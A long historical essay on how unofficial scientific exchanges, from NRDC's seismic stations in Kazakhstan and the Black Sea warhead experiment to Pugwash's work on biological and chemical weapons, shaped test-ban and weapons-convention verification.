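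To satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to switch off the instruments if testing resumed. Testing resumed on 26 February 1987. A few days before each explosion, a military official flew to every station and sealed the equipment, and delays in getting the team back kept the stations shut down about half the time. The stations therefore never recorded a Soviet nuclear test and could not directly settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Cochran replied that their purpose was to show how to detect secret tests, and that the shutdowns gave NRDC formal advance notice of explosions that Moscow had never before announced.

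The team put high-frequency instruments at the bottom of boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from wind and surface noise. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, show an early recording of a tremor 626 kilometres away with clear signals up to at least 30 hertz. These high frequencies mattered because Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that 40 such stations, 25 of them on Soviet soil, could enforce a one-kiloton limit even if a country cheated by muffling the explosion completely. Their calculation assumed quiet sites and rock that carried high frequencies well, and the first data fitted both assumptions.

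The stations also recorded American tests in Nevada, whose yields the US government knew. A P wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction, so these recordings helped determine the disputed correction. The preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

In September 1987 the team fired three chemical charges in Kazakhstan. According to Khalturin and colleagues, two nine-ton charges registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and a 20-ton charge registered only 2.7 because it blew out of the ground. The nine-ton charges gave signals about as strong as those expected from a five-kiloton bomb muffled by a factor of 70. Soviet scientists then expressed interest in keeping the three stations and adding five more, each over 1,000 kilometres away, Physics Today reported that November.

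### The American reaction

The US government helped the project at first, issuing an export licence for the seismometers in little more than a week, partly thanks to DeWind's connections in the administration. It was much less willing to let Soviet scientists work in the United States. When NRDC invited five of them in September 1986 to choose sites in Nevada, officials delayed their visas. They then said the scientists could see the proposed sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the government's preferred method of measuring yields. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Cochran as saying that officials had barred the scientists from the sites because they did not represent their government.

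CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock and hence the yield. The method can be accurate, but it requires access to the testing country's site and reliable information about the rock and the cable's placement. It also measures only announced explosions. Adopting it would help a government enforce the 150-kiloton limit but not a complete ban, so the choice of method had political consequences.

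The Soviet visitors refused the condition. They spent their seven days in California, where the two teams chose sites from slides, rock samples and maps. NRDC's full stations in Nevada and California were delayed until 1988, when the administration let the Soviet seismologists come.

The House of Representatives was more receptive, and in August 1986 it voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, had attended the Moscow workshop and worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey, who showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the Soviet display of openness had a "dramatic impact" there. They were assessing their own project, but the contact with Paine and Markey makes some influence likely. The Senate did not agree to stop testing until 1992,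 after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### A visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar

After the chemical explosions, Velikhov took Cochran, Archambeau, three congressmen and their aides to the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet government still described as a satellite tracker. The Reagan administration suspected that it would guide interceptors against incoming warheads, a task called battle management.

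The group had four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs. The visitors found shoddy buildings with no protection against a nearby nuclear blast. The spacing of the antenna elements also showed that the radar would work at a wavelength too long for battle management. It was an early-warning radar, as the CIA had concluded in a secret report of June 1986.

The delegation also said that the radar did not yet violate the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). This was wrong, because the treaty did not allow even an early-warning radar so far from the border. A State Department spokesman repeated that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. In 1989 Cochran correctly told reporters that the radar was "not a threat, although it is a violation".

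Hoffman found a memo of December 1986, nine months before the visit, in which a Soviet official privately admitted the violation, so the visitors told Moscow nothing new. But they exposed the satellite story, and seven weeks later Gorbachev told George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz and both houses of Congress had been demanding more than that for months, so the visit was at best one pressure among several.

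### The warhead on the Slava

Velikhov and Cochran then turned to warheads at sea. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit ship-based nuclear cruise missiles, which could reach Moscow from European waters. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, and it opposed Soviet inspections outright (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, *The Black Sea Experiment*, 1990). The two governments had agreed at their December 1987 summit to run experiments on the question, but they ran none.

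Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away detectors could pick up a warhead. One academician claimed kilometres, while a joint study by Sagdeev's and von Hippel's groups estimated tens of metres. Gorbachev ordered the military to supply a real warhead for a trial, over the objections of the head of a weapons laboratory.

On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launch tubes. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, a paper for a meeting that CISAC co-sponsored, describes seven experiments. These four show the range of results:

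| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium detector for gamma rays | On the launch tube, about 0.7 metres from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors on two helicopters | About 30 and 76 metres away | Found the warhead and placed it in the right part of the ship |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a passing vessel | Alongside the cruiser | Could not separate the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel |
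| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Found nothing |

The germanium detector can identify radioactive isotopes because each gives off gamma rays of particular energies. A KGB officer allowed the Americans ten minutes, but they collected data for about 24 minutes by adding "setup and calibration" periods. The detector counted 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990) that the equipment could probably have identified the isotopes from four metres.

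The helicopters could detect warheads from farther away because their detectors were much larger and counted neutrons, which plutonium-240 emits. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and looked for readings too high to be explained by background fluctuations. At 30 metres, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it gave 2.9, just above a threshold of 2.7. The Soviet Navy had already flown the system past NATO ships in the late 1970s and, by this account, had found nuclear weapons aboard several American ones.

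Hiding a warhead from such instruments would not be hard. Fetter and colleagues calculated that a layer of tungsten inside the launch tube would have blocked the gamma rays, though an inspector could look for it. The navy could also move the warhead to a part of the ship that inspectors did not visit. It is harder to hide a warhead from an active detector, which fires neutrons at an object and detects the fission they cause. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) cited the Black Sea test in explaining how difficult it would be to prove that a satellite contained a warhead.

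A detector that can prove a warhead is real may also reveal how it works. The American team concluded that it had learned nothing sensitive about the design, but the Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran reports that scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California compared the published measurements with a library of American designs and worked out the warhead's general type. He thought the disclosure was harmless, but a government asked to accept such inspections could reasonably object.

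Soon afterwards Cochran told General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviet Union seemed ready to store its short-range naval weapons on shore if the United States did the same. Powell refused in writing that December, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify such a step. In September 1991 President Bush unilaterally announced much the same measure, and Gorbachev followed a week later. Both sides carried out their pledges without any joint means of checking them, although the experiment had shown that verification was partly possible.

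Workshops that grew out of these contacts had a clearer success. In October 1991, at one that von Hippel and Cochran had helped to organise, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that Moscow dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, between 1993 and 2013, and American monitors visited the plants that did the work. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, and the link between the workshop and the deal is about as direct as any that an unofficial dialogue has left. But the economic collapse also gave Moscow a strong reason to accept, and the account comes from the organisers themselves.

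### From private stations to official protocols

In 1987 the governments sent their own specialists to Geneva to settle how to verify the 150-kiloton limit. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, these scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories proposed comparing methods on real explosions. In 1988 Shultz and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed an agreement for the experiment. Each country fired one bomb at its own test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September, while the other country's team measured the yield with cables beside the explosion.

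New protocols followed in June 1990. For tests above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure the yield with cables or with seismometers at three named stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors. The treaty now allowed foreign seismic instruments on Soviet soil, which Pugwash scientists had proposed in 1962. The Senate approved the limit unanimously on 25 September 1990, making verifiable a commitment that the two sides had disputed for years. The Soviet Union conducted its last test a month later, before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never had a chance to use their new rights there.

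The private project came first and probably made it easier for Soviet officials to accept foreign teams near a test site. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *It's Encouraging*, noted that the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification soon after Moscow approved the stations. But the timing alone doesn't show that the stations led to the talks, and Gorbachev wanted such talks anyway. The official experiment also relied on the method that the private scientists had opposed. Those scientists had shown that a complete ban could be monitored, but the governments used their new willingness to cooperate to verify a limit high enough to let testing continue.

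### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The American law that stopped testing in 1992 also required the government to start negotiating a complete ban. Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin had observed a new moratorium since October 1991, and France had joined it. As the main nuclear powers moved toward a ban, talks in Geneva produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, however small.

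The Group of Scientific Experts, whose members were appointed by governments, designed the test ban treaty's monitoring network. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996) attributes seismology's growth into a modern science largely to the research funding that the American and Soviet governments began providing after the failed talks around 1960. The group met in Geneva from 1976 to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. It ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and a third, which began in 1995, became the prototype for the treaty's system. The stations in Kazakhstan had contributed publicity for the idea of such a network and some useful data, but not its design.

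The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. Nine have not: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Von Hippel and colleagues note that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has nonetheless kept to the ban since 1998.

A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although the treaty is not in force. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and a little over 300 of these now operate. Seismometers detect underground explosions, and underwater microphones detect those at sea. Other instruments pick up low-frequency sound in the air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Analysts in Vienna combine the data into bulletins for the member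 states, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was smaller than a kiloton.

Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, but von Hippel and colleagues write that Washington has offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council could vote to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor to look for radioactive gas leaking from the ground. These inspections cannot begin until all nine remaining required states ratify the treaty.

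## Pugwash and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, 1959–1997

Pugwash scientists worked on chemical and biological weapons for decades, often with the same people discussing both in the same meetings, and governments eventually banned both. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate that can enter private factories. Comparing the two treaties helps show how much the scientists could achieve and how much depended on governments, companies and the weapons themselves.

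### From one conference to a study group

During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused American forces of spreading disease. The United States wanted the Red Cross to investigate, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in the Security Council, and no neutral body ever examined the charge. The episode drew Pugwash to the subject, and its fifth conference, in August 1959, dealt only with chemical and biological weapons. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), helped to plan the conference and led Pugwash's work on these weapons for decades.

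The fullest account is Julian Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). He was a British chemist who had taken part in Pugwash since the late 1960s, and he called his conclusions about its influence tentative. He considers the 1959 meeting the first of the cold war at which specialists from East and West discussed biological and chemical weapons. Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist with long links to his country's chemical weapons work, told the meeting how small a dose of the newest nerve agents would kill through the skin. The US Army kept its own estimates secret for another 20 years.

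The participants concluded that any country might make chemical or biological weapons and that controlling them by inspection "seems incomparably more difficult" than controlling nuclear arms. They therefore asked every country to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids their use in war and which the United States had not ratified. They also wanted governments to end secrecy in the relevant sciences, and the United Nations to set up a scientific body that could investigate accusations.

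Four years later, at Dubrovnik, two Czechoslovak scientists warned that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones and might suit terrorists. Kaplan, Matthew Meselson and others talked on the beach about the Western European Union, a defence pact whose inspectors were already visiting laboratories in member countries. They suggested trying similar inspections in a few Western, Eastern and neutral states, and in 1964 Pugwash set up a Biological Warfare Study Group to work on the idea. Some members also wanted a forum that physicists did not dominate. In 1962 a Pugwash working group had concluded that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also work for biological ones, a conclusion that astonished Perry Robinson when he reread it.

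*The control of biological weapons and the work of the Pugwash Conferences* (Guthrie, 2025) reproduces the group's early agenda, which included how to tell defensive research from offensive, how to handle accusations, and what inspectors would need to take with them. According to a report among Meselson's papers, members believed by April 1965 that biological weapons were still fit only for limited military uses, so there was time to stop them. That autumn the group decided to leave chemical weapons aside, because armies relied on them too heavily for a quick agreement.

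### The trial inspections

Pugwash first tried inspections at four laboratories, in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague. It had little money for research, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which opened in 1966 with funding from the Swedish parliament, took over the project. The study group stopped meeting after 1969 because so many of its members were working with SIPRI.

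SIPRI's *Technical Aspects of Early Warning and Verification* (1975) describes a larger trial, which ran from 1968 to the middle of 1969. The organisers approached 22 non-secret research institutes and vaccine or drug producers, and 14 agreed to take part. They were in nine European countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain. "We probably helped ourselves a little in the selection," the organisers admitted, since they had chosen places where they knew people. In a letter of February 1968 in Meselson's papers, for example, SIPRI asked him to suggest laboratories and reminded him of a West German one whose director was his friend.

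A visit usually lasted a day or two. Beforehand, the management filled in a questionnaire about buildings, equipment, the microbes grown there, staff skills, vaccinations and restrictions on visitors. Under the final version of the scheme, the management would post the answers where its own staff could read them, so that anyone who spotted an error could tell the inspectors. Two scientists and a secretary then toured the site and talked to whoever was working there. They concentrated on a few critical points and did not need to see a whole production process, so firms could keep most of their trade secrets. For future inspections, SIPRI suggested looking for things that did not fit a laboratory's stated purpose, such as safety precautions stricter than a vaccine needed, or workers whose blood contained antibodies to a disease the laboratory did not officially handle.

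The trial showed that companies would let foreign scientists in, although the visits took considerable time and money. One very large producer spent nearly as much on its visit as the roughly $11,000 that SIPRI spent on the whole trial, but the organisers expected repeat visits to be much cheaper. The trial could not show that inspectors would detect a violation, because none of the laboratories was committing one. The team considered secretly converting one laboratory to see whether colleagues would notice, but this would have cost about $100,000. Instead they asked 77 scientists how likely a sixth visit, unannounced and with full access to records, would be to expose secret production of roughly ten kilograms of microbial material. The average answer was about one in two, and those who had not taken part in the inspections were more pessimistic. SIPRI stressed that this figure was very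 rough. In the trial itself, visa rules gave every laboratory at least several weeks' warning.

For a permanent system, the team proposed throwing a die for each laboratory twice a year. The riskiest laboratories would be visited unless the die showed a six, and the least risky only if it showed a one. If each visit had an even chance of detecting cheating, a cheat in the riskiest group would face a 42 per cent chance of exposure at each throw (5/6 × 1/2) and about 66 per cent over a year. In the least risky group, the chance over a year would be about 16 per cent. The team also wanted tamper-proof instruments, which did not exist, to record the heat given off by fermentation tanks between visits, since each process has a characteristic pattern. The idea closely resembled the sealed seismic station of 1962.

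The method also applied only to sites that a government had declared. SIPRI thought a government was more likely to make biological weapons in an isolated plant than alongside civilian work. It also argued that the staff would have to keep in touch with other scientists, and that military security officers would struggle to control those contacts.

### Nixon's decision and Meselson's advice

A presidential decision ended the American programme before there was a treaty. Meselson had studied biological weapons in the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the American arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls a colonel at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre, telling him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was the best reason to give up biological weapons. The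 United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap substitute would mainly help its rivals.

Meselson later helped to organise a letter in which about 5,000 scientists asked President Johnson for a review of policy. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) reports that the former defence secretary Ashton Carter, speaking at a symposium, called him responsible for the BWC "more than any other person in the world".

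Pugwash's share of the credit for this depends on how Meselson reached Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Perry Robinson writes that Kissinger first encountered serious thinking about biological arms control in May 1967, when he and Meselson were both at Pugwash workshops in Marianske Lazne, Czechoslovakia. But Meselson remembers getting to know Kissinger over lunches next door to his Harvard laboratory, and joining Kissinger's monthly arms control seminar in 1966. After the 1968 election they ran into each other at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's "thing" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. They would very probably have had this conversation without Pugwash.

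Other pressures pushed the same way. Opponents of the Vietnam War objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides there, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve agent test. Government officials doubted that germ weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" (quoted in *Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

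Nixon had not yet decided what to do about toxins, the poisons that living things make and that chemists can sometimes make too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. Kissinger's paper for the president included a compromise that would give up toxins from organisms but keep synthetic ones. On 20 January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger *What Policy for Toxins?*, arguing that the United States would lose nothing important by treating all toxins as biological weapons. Nixon chose that option in February.

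Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the president had been persuaded by a passage in the paper, borrowed from a newspaper editorial, that asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. A dated letter and a copy with notes by Kissinger's assistant support the claim that the paper reached the White House, but the evidence for its effect on Nixon is Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him. In a 2010 email Meselson described himself as "on the periphery" and gave much of the credit to Kissinger, who had made each department argue for and against every option. Meselson's account of his role is more modest than Carter's tribute and fits the documents better.

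### The Biological Weapons Convention

The British government had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Fred Mulley, the minister in charge, told the cabinet in July 1968 that a chemical ban was out of reach while the United States stayed outside the Geneva Protocol. According to Perry Robinson, people at SIPRI had told British ministers about the trial inspections and encouraged them to go ahead. Yet SIPRI, which Pugwash had helped to create, publicly opposed separating the two kinds of weapon, the step that made agreement possible. It feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would seem to excuse chemical ones. British Pugwash's statement that the BWC "resulted from close cooperation" between Pugwash, WHO and a United Nations committee mentions neither this disagreement nor Nixon's role.

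Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. This is a general-purpose criterion, which bans materials according to the purpose they are held for, not by a fixed list. A vaccine maker may keep a small culture of anthrax, but an army that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty. The rule also covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972, including those genetic engineers have made since. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which was Meselson's position in 1970. This rules out the middle course that Kissinger's paper had offered.

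The weakness of such a rule is that somebody has to judge purpose. Britain copied the criterion into its criminal law in 1974, and The Trench's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BWTC* discusses the trial of a 16-year-old who had tried to buy ten milligrams of abrin, a plant toxin, online. A criminal court can question witnesses and examine a defendant's computer, but members of the BWC gave nobody comparable powers over a state. They can consult each other or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, as the Soviet Union did during the Korean War.

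Negotiators knew about the SIPRI trials but had decided by early 1971 not to pursue serious verification. An early British draft would have let the Secretary-General of the United Nations investigate complaints of germ weapons use, but the American and Soviet governments left this out of their agreed text. American officials doubted that inspections could work and saw little to lose from a treaty without them, since the United States had already given up the weapons. Soviet leaders had long objected to foreign inspectors. Perry Robinson suggests that the two powers accepted the omission for different reasons, and Soviet behaviour after 1972 supports this.

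### What the Soviet Union did with an unverifiable promise

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary states for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in the early 1970s its leaders began a huge expansion of their germ weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also made medical products. Not all scientists with access to the Kremlin wanted disarmament. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had pressed Brezhnev's government to exploit the new molecular biology. Velikhov later held the same post when he won approval for the seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

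In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty gave nobody a right to visit the city. Meselson examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and thought it plausible. In 1992 he led a team to Sverdlovsk. The team's map placed most of the victims in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day, which ruled out meat as the cause. Guthrie reasonably lists this confirmation among Pugwash's achievements, though it came 13 years after the outbreak and depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union. Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted that the programme existed.

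Outsiders could also make false accusations. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, called "yellow rain", over villagers in Laos and Cambodia. United Nations investigators reached no conclusion. Meselson, Perry Robinson and Jeanne Guillemin argued that the evidence no longer supported the charge, and Meselson and others identified the yellow spots as bee droppings. The most prominent public American charge was therefore probably false, while a far larger violation continued in secret. The treaty had no procedure that could have settled either case.

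Inspections of the kind SIPRI tried would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide. In January 1991, after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain, a British and American team visited several Biopreparat institutes and left convinced that the work was offensive. But SIPRI's assumptions look optimistic in hindsight, because the Soviet government mixed weapons work with civilian science on a large scale and its security services kept most of the programme secret for more than 15 years.

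### The workshops on chemical weapons

Article IX of the BWC obliged members to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons too. Pugwash set up a Chemical Warfare Study Group in 1974 to help, and 312 people from 38 countries attended its 25 meetings over 18 years. The group ran trial inspections at chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, then in the United States, Sweden and Switzerland, and finally in East Germany in 1987. Companies such as Bayer and Shell cooperated.

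For years Pugwash had little official negotiation to influence. In 1982 it reported in its newsletter that American–Soviet talks were at a standstill, largely because of the yellow rain charges. Serious multilateral talks began in Geneva in 1984, and diplomats started coming to the workshops, which Pugwash now usually held in the same city. By 1992 members of national negotiating teams outnumbered the other participants, so the workshops had in effect become track 1.5. Meselson and Perry Robinson were by then running the Harvard Sussex Program, a joint research project of their two universities. The program published a quarterly bulletin from 1988 and organised much of the policy work behind the meetings.

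The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Several of its provisions resemble earlier Pugwash work, but the strength of the connection varies.

The evidence is strongest for the inspection of ordinary chemical plants. Perry Robinson reports that negotiators copied the group's method of learning by trial when they encouraged governments to hold their own inspections, and that the group then compared the results. The treaty's inspectors do the same kind of work, though governments planned it in far more detail. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987), for example, worked out the staff an inspectorate would need for stockpiles, weapons plants and civilian industry.

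In 1990 the group and SIPRI studied thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that textile firms also use as a solvent. Iraq had been buying it on the world market. Perry Robinson says the study had "concrete influence" on the treaty's lists of chemicals. Thiodiglycol is on those lists, but several governments had already restricted its export, so it would almost certainly have been listed anyway. The study more probably influenced how the treaty tracks such dual-use chemicals. Finnish and Dutch laboratories had also worked with the group to compare methods for identifying traces of chemical weapons in dirty samples, a task the treaty now gives to approved laboratories around the world.

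The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon is based on the BWC. It covers any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The Harvard Sussex Program argued hard for this wording, but the British government had already introduced the criterion in the BWC. The CWC's boldest provision, short-notice inspections that the accused country cannot refuse, came from the American draft treaty of 1984. The Soviet Union accepted it in 1987, more because of Gorbachev's new policy on inspection than because of any workshop.

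### How the OPCW checks compliance

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the system. By 2025 it had 193 member states and a staff of about 500. The checks work in four steps:

1. Within 30 days of joining, a country declares its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Each year it also reports on civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern.
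2. The country destroys its weapons while inspectors watch and count. They stay on site as long as a destruction plant is running.
3. Inspectors pay routine visits to civilian industry to confirm that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making weapons there.
4. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not.

For routine visits, the treaty sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how common they are in commerce. These are the main thresholds, in production or use per year:

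| Group | Example | Country declares a site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: hardly any peaceful use | Sarin, ricin | 100 grams | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

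The Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's three schedules. The schedules are used to determine where inspectors go. Chlorine is on none of them, but a government that drops it on a town still breaks the treaty.

In a challenge inspection, the accused country gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The country must let the team reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival and grant some access inside within 108 hours. It may cover secret equipment or restrict which rooms the inspectors see, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying with the treaty. No member requested a challenge inspection in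 the treaty's first 25 years. Governments seem to fear revealing their intelligence sources, failing to find anything, or provoking a challenge in return.

In July 2023 the OPCW verified that the last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed. By then its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of agent from eight countries. They inspect industrial plants about 240 times in a normal year, but several thousand plants qualify, so a single plant can wait many years for an inspection.

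The OPCW's confirmations of destruction cover only the weapons that states declare. On 27 September 2017 the organisation confirmed the destruction of the weapons that Pugwash's *Chemical and biological weapons* describes as "possessed by the Russian Federation". Less than six months later, someone in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia but did not request a challenge inspection. OPCW scientists confirmed which agent it was, and members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons.

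### Why only one treaty got inspectors

Chemical weapons are easier to verify than biological ones partly for physical reasons. Armies need chemical weapons by the tonne. The shells and tanks take up space, factories need large quantities of a few ingredients, and the agents break down into substances that a laboratory can still identify months later. An inspector can therefore compare what a country bought with what it made and destroyed. This accounting fails with microbes, because ten rounds of division turn one cell into about a thousand. A laboratory can destroy all but a tiny sample of its stock before a visit and regrow it afterward, in equipment that could equally be used to make vaccines. Finding the microbe may prove little if it also occurs in local animals.

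Microbes are easier to control in one respect, because they weaken in storage. Most of those SIPRI considered lost half their strength in three to six months when refrigerated, and a stock with a six-month half-life would fall to a tenth of its strength in about 20 months. SIPRI concluded that if inspectors could stop production, hidden stockpiles would soon not matter. The Soviet Union dealt with this decay by keeping factories ready to start production in a crisis, so inspectors would have had to look for idle capacity as well as weapons.

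Physics and biology cannot be the whole explanation, because negotiators in 1971 rejected even the partial checks that SIPRI had tested. By the time the CWC was completed, Moscow had accepted inspectors at missile plants, Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, and the cold war had ended. American officials had not treated Soviet germ weapons as a serious danger in 1971, but they could see large Soviet stocks of nerve gas and wanted proof that these were destroyed.

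The chemical industry's support also mattered. According to Meselson, American chemical companies had a poor public reputation after Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, and saw an advantage in opposing chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont released staff to help design the inspections, partly to make sure they did not harm business. Pugwash had been talking to such firms since the 1970s. Perry Robinson thinks, plausibly, that the companies might have cooperated anyway, but more slowly and with more friction.

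The drug industry's trade association opposed visits to its members' factories when governments tried to add inspections to the BWC, an effort that failed in 2001. Meselson believes that the association never asked its members. After the talks collapsed, the head of Merck told him that he would welcome inspections, because a drug company's secrets are in its research laboratories and not on the production line, though this was only one executive's opinion. Industry resistance cannot explain why the original treaty had no inspectors, since drug and vaccine makers had let SIPRI visit in 1968 and 1969.

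The toxins show that much of the difference was political. Both treaties cover ricin and saxitoxin, a poison that some algae make. Because both toxins are on Schedule 1 of the CWC, a laboratory that makes more than a small quantity of either is subject to visits by inspectors from The Hague, whereas a laboratory growing anthrax is not subject to any international inspection.

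## Unofficial biosecurity dialogues since 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. In the spring of 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, circulated a complete draft. Under it, each country would declare its most sensitive sites, such as biodefence laboratories and some vaccine plants. A small inspectorate would visit a random selection of them, with notice, and could investigate a suspected violation if a member asked.

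The United States rejected the draft that July and refused to work on amendments. American officials argued that the visits would not expose cheating, because a country could hide weapons work in an undeclared laboratory, and that they might reveal the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiations, and the members had to suspend their five-yearly review conference for a year.

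The first objection had some merit. The experts SIPRI consulted had doubted that even unannounced visits would reliably catch a cheat, and the protocol's visits would have been milder. But the protocol's supporters were comparing it with the existing treaty, which allowed no visits.

When the conference resumed in 2002, members agreed only to hold annual discussions on less divisive subjects, including national laws, the security of pathogen collections and, in 2005, codes of conduct for scientists. Unofficial groups worked on largely the same subjects. Codes of conduct can be adopted without a treaty or the disclosure of secrets. They also address individual scientists, who had begun to look like a threat themselves. In autumn 2001 someone had posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an American army laboratory.

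### The main channels

National science academies acted first. In 2005 their worldwide network, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), issued a Statement on Biosecurity that more than 60 academies endorsed, according to slides by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023). Later the American and Chinese academies sponsored workshops on emerging infections and laboratory safety, where people who ran high-containment laboratories in the two countries could compare practices.

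The Johns Hopkins centre, a research institute in Baltimore, began dialogues in the 2010s. One was between Americans and Indians, another began with Singapore and expanded to other Southeast Asian countries, and a third involved Chinese experts. The participants were mostly scientists, public health specialists and former officials, sometimes with serving officials present. The Indian and Southeast Asian meetings have mainly produced reports and working relationships, which may help in an outbreak but are not agreements that governments can sign. The centre's contacts with Chinese experts led to a text that governments are still debating.

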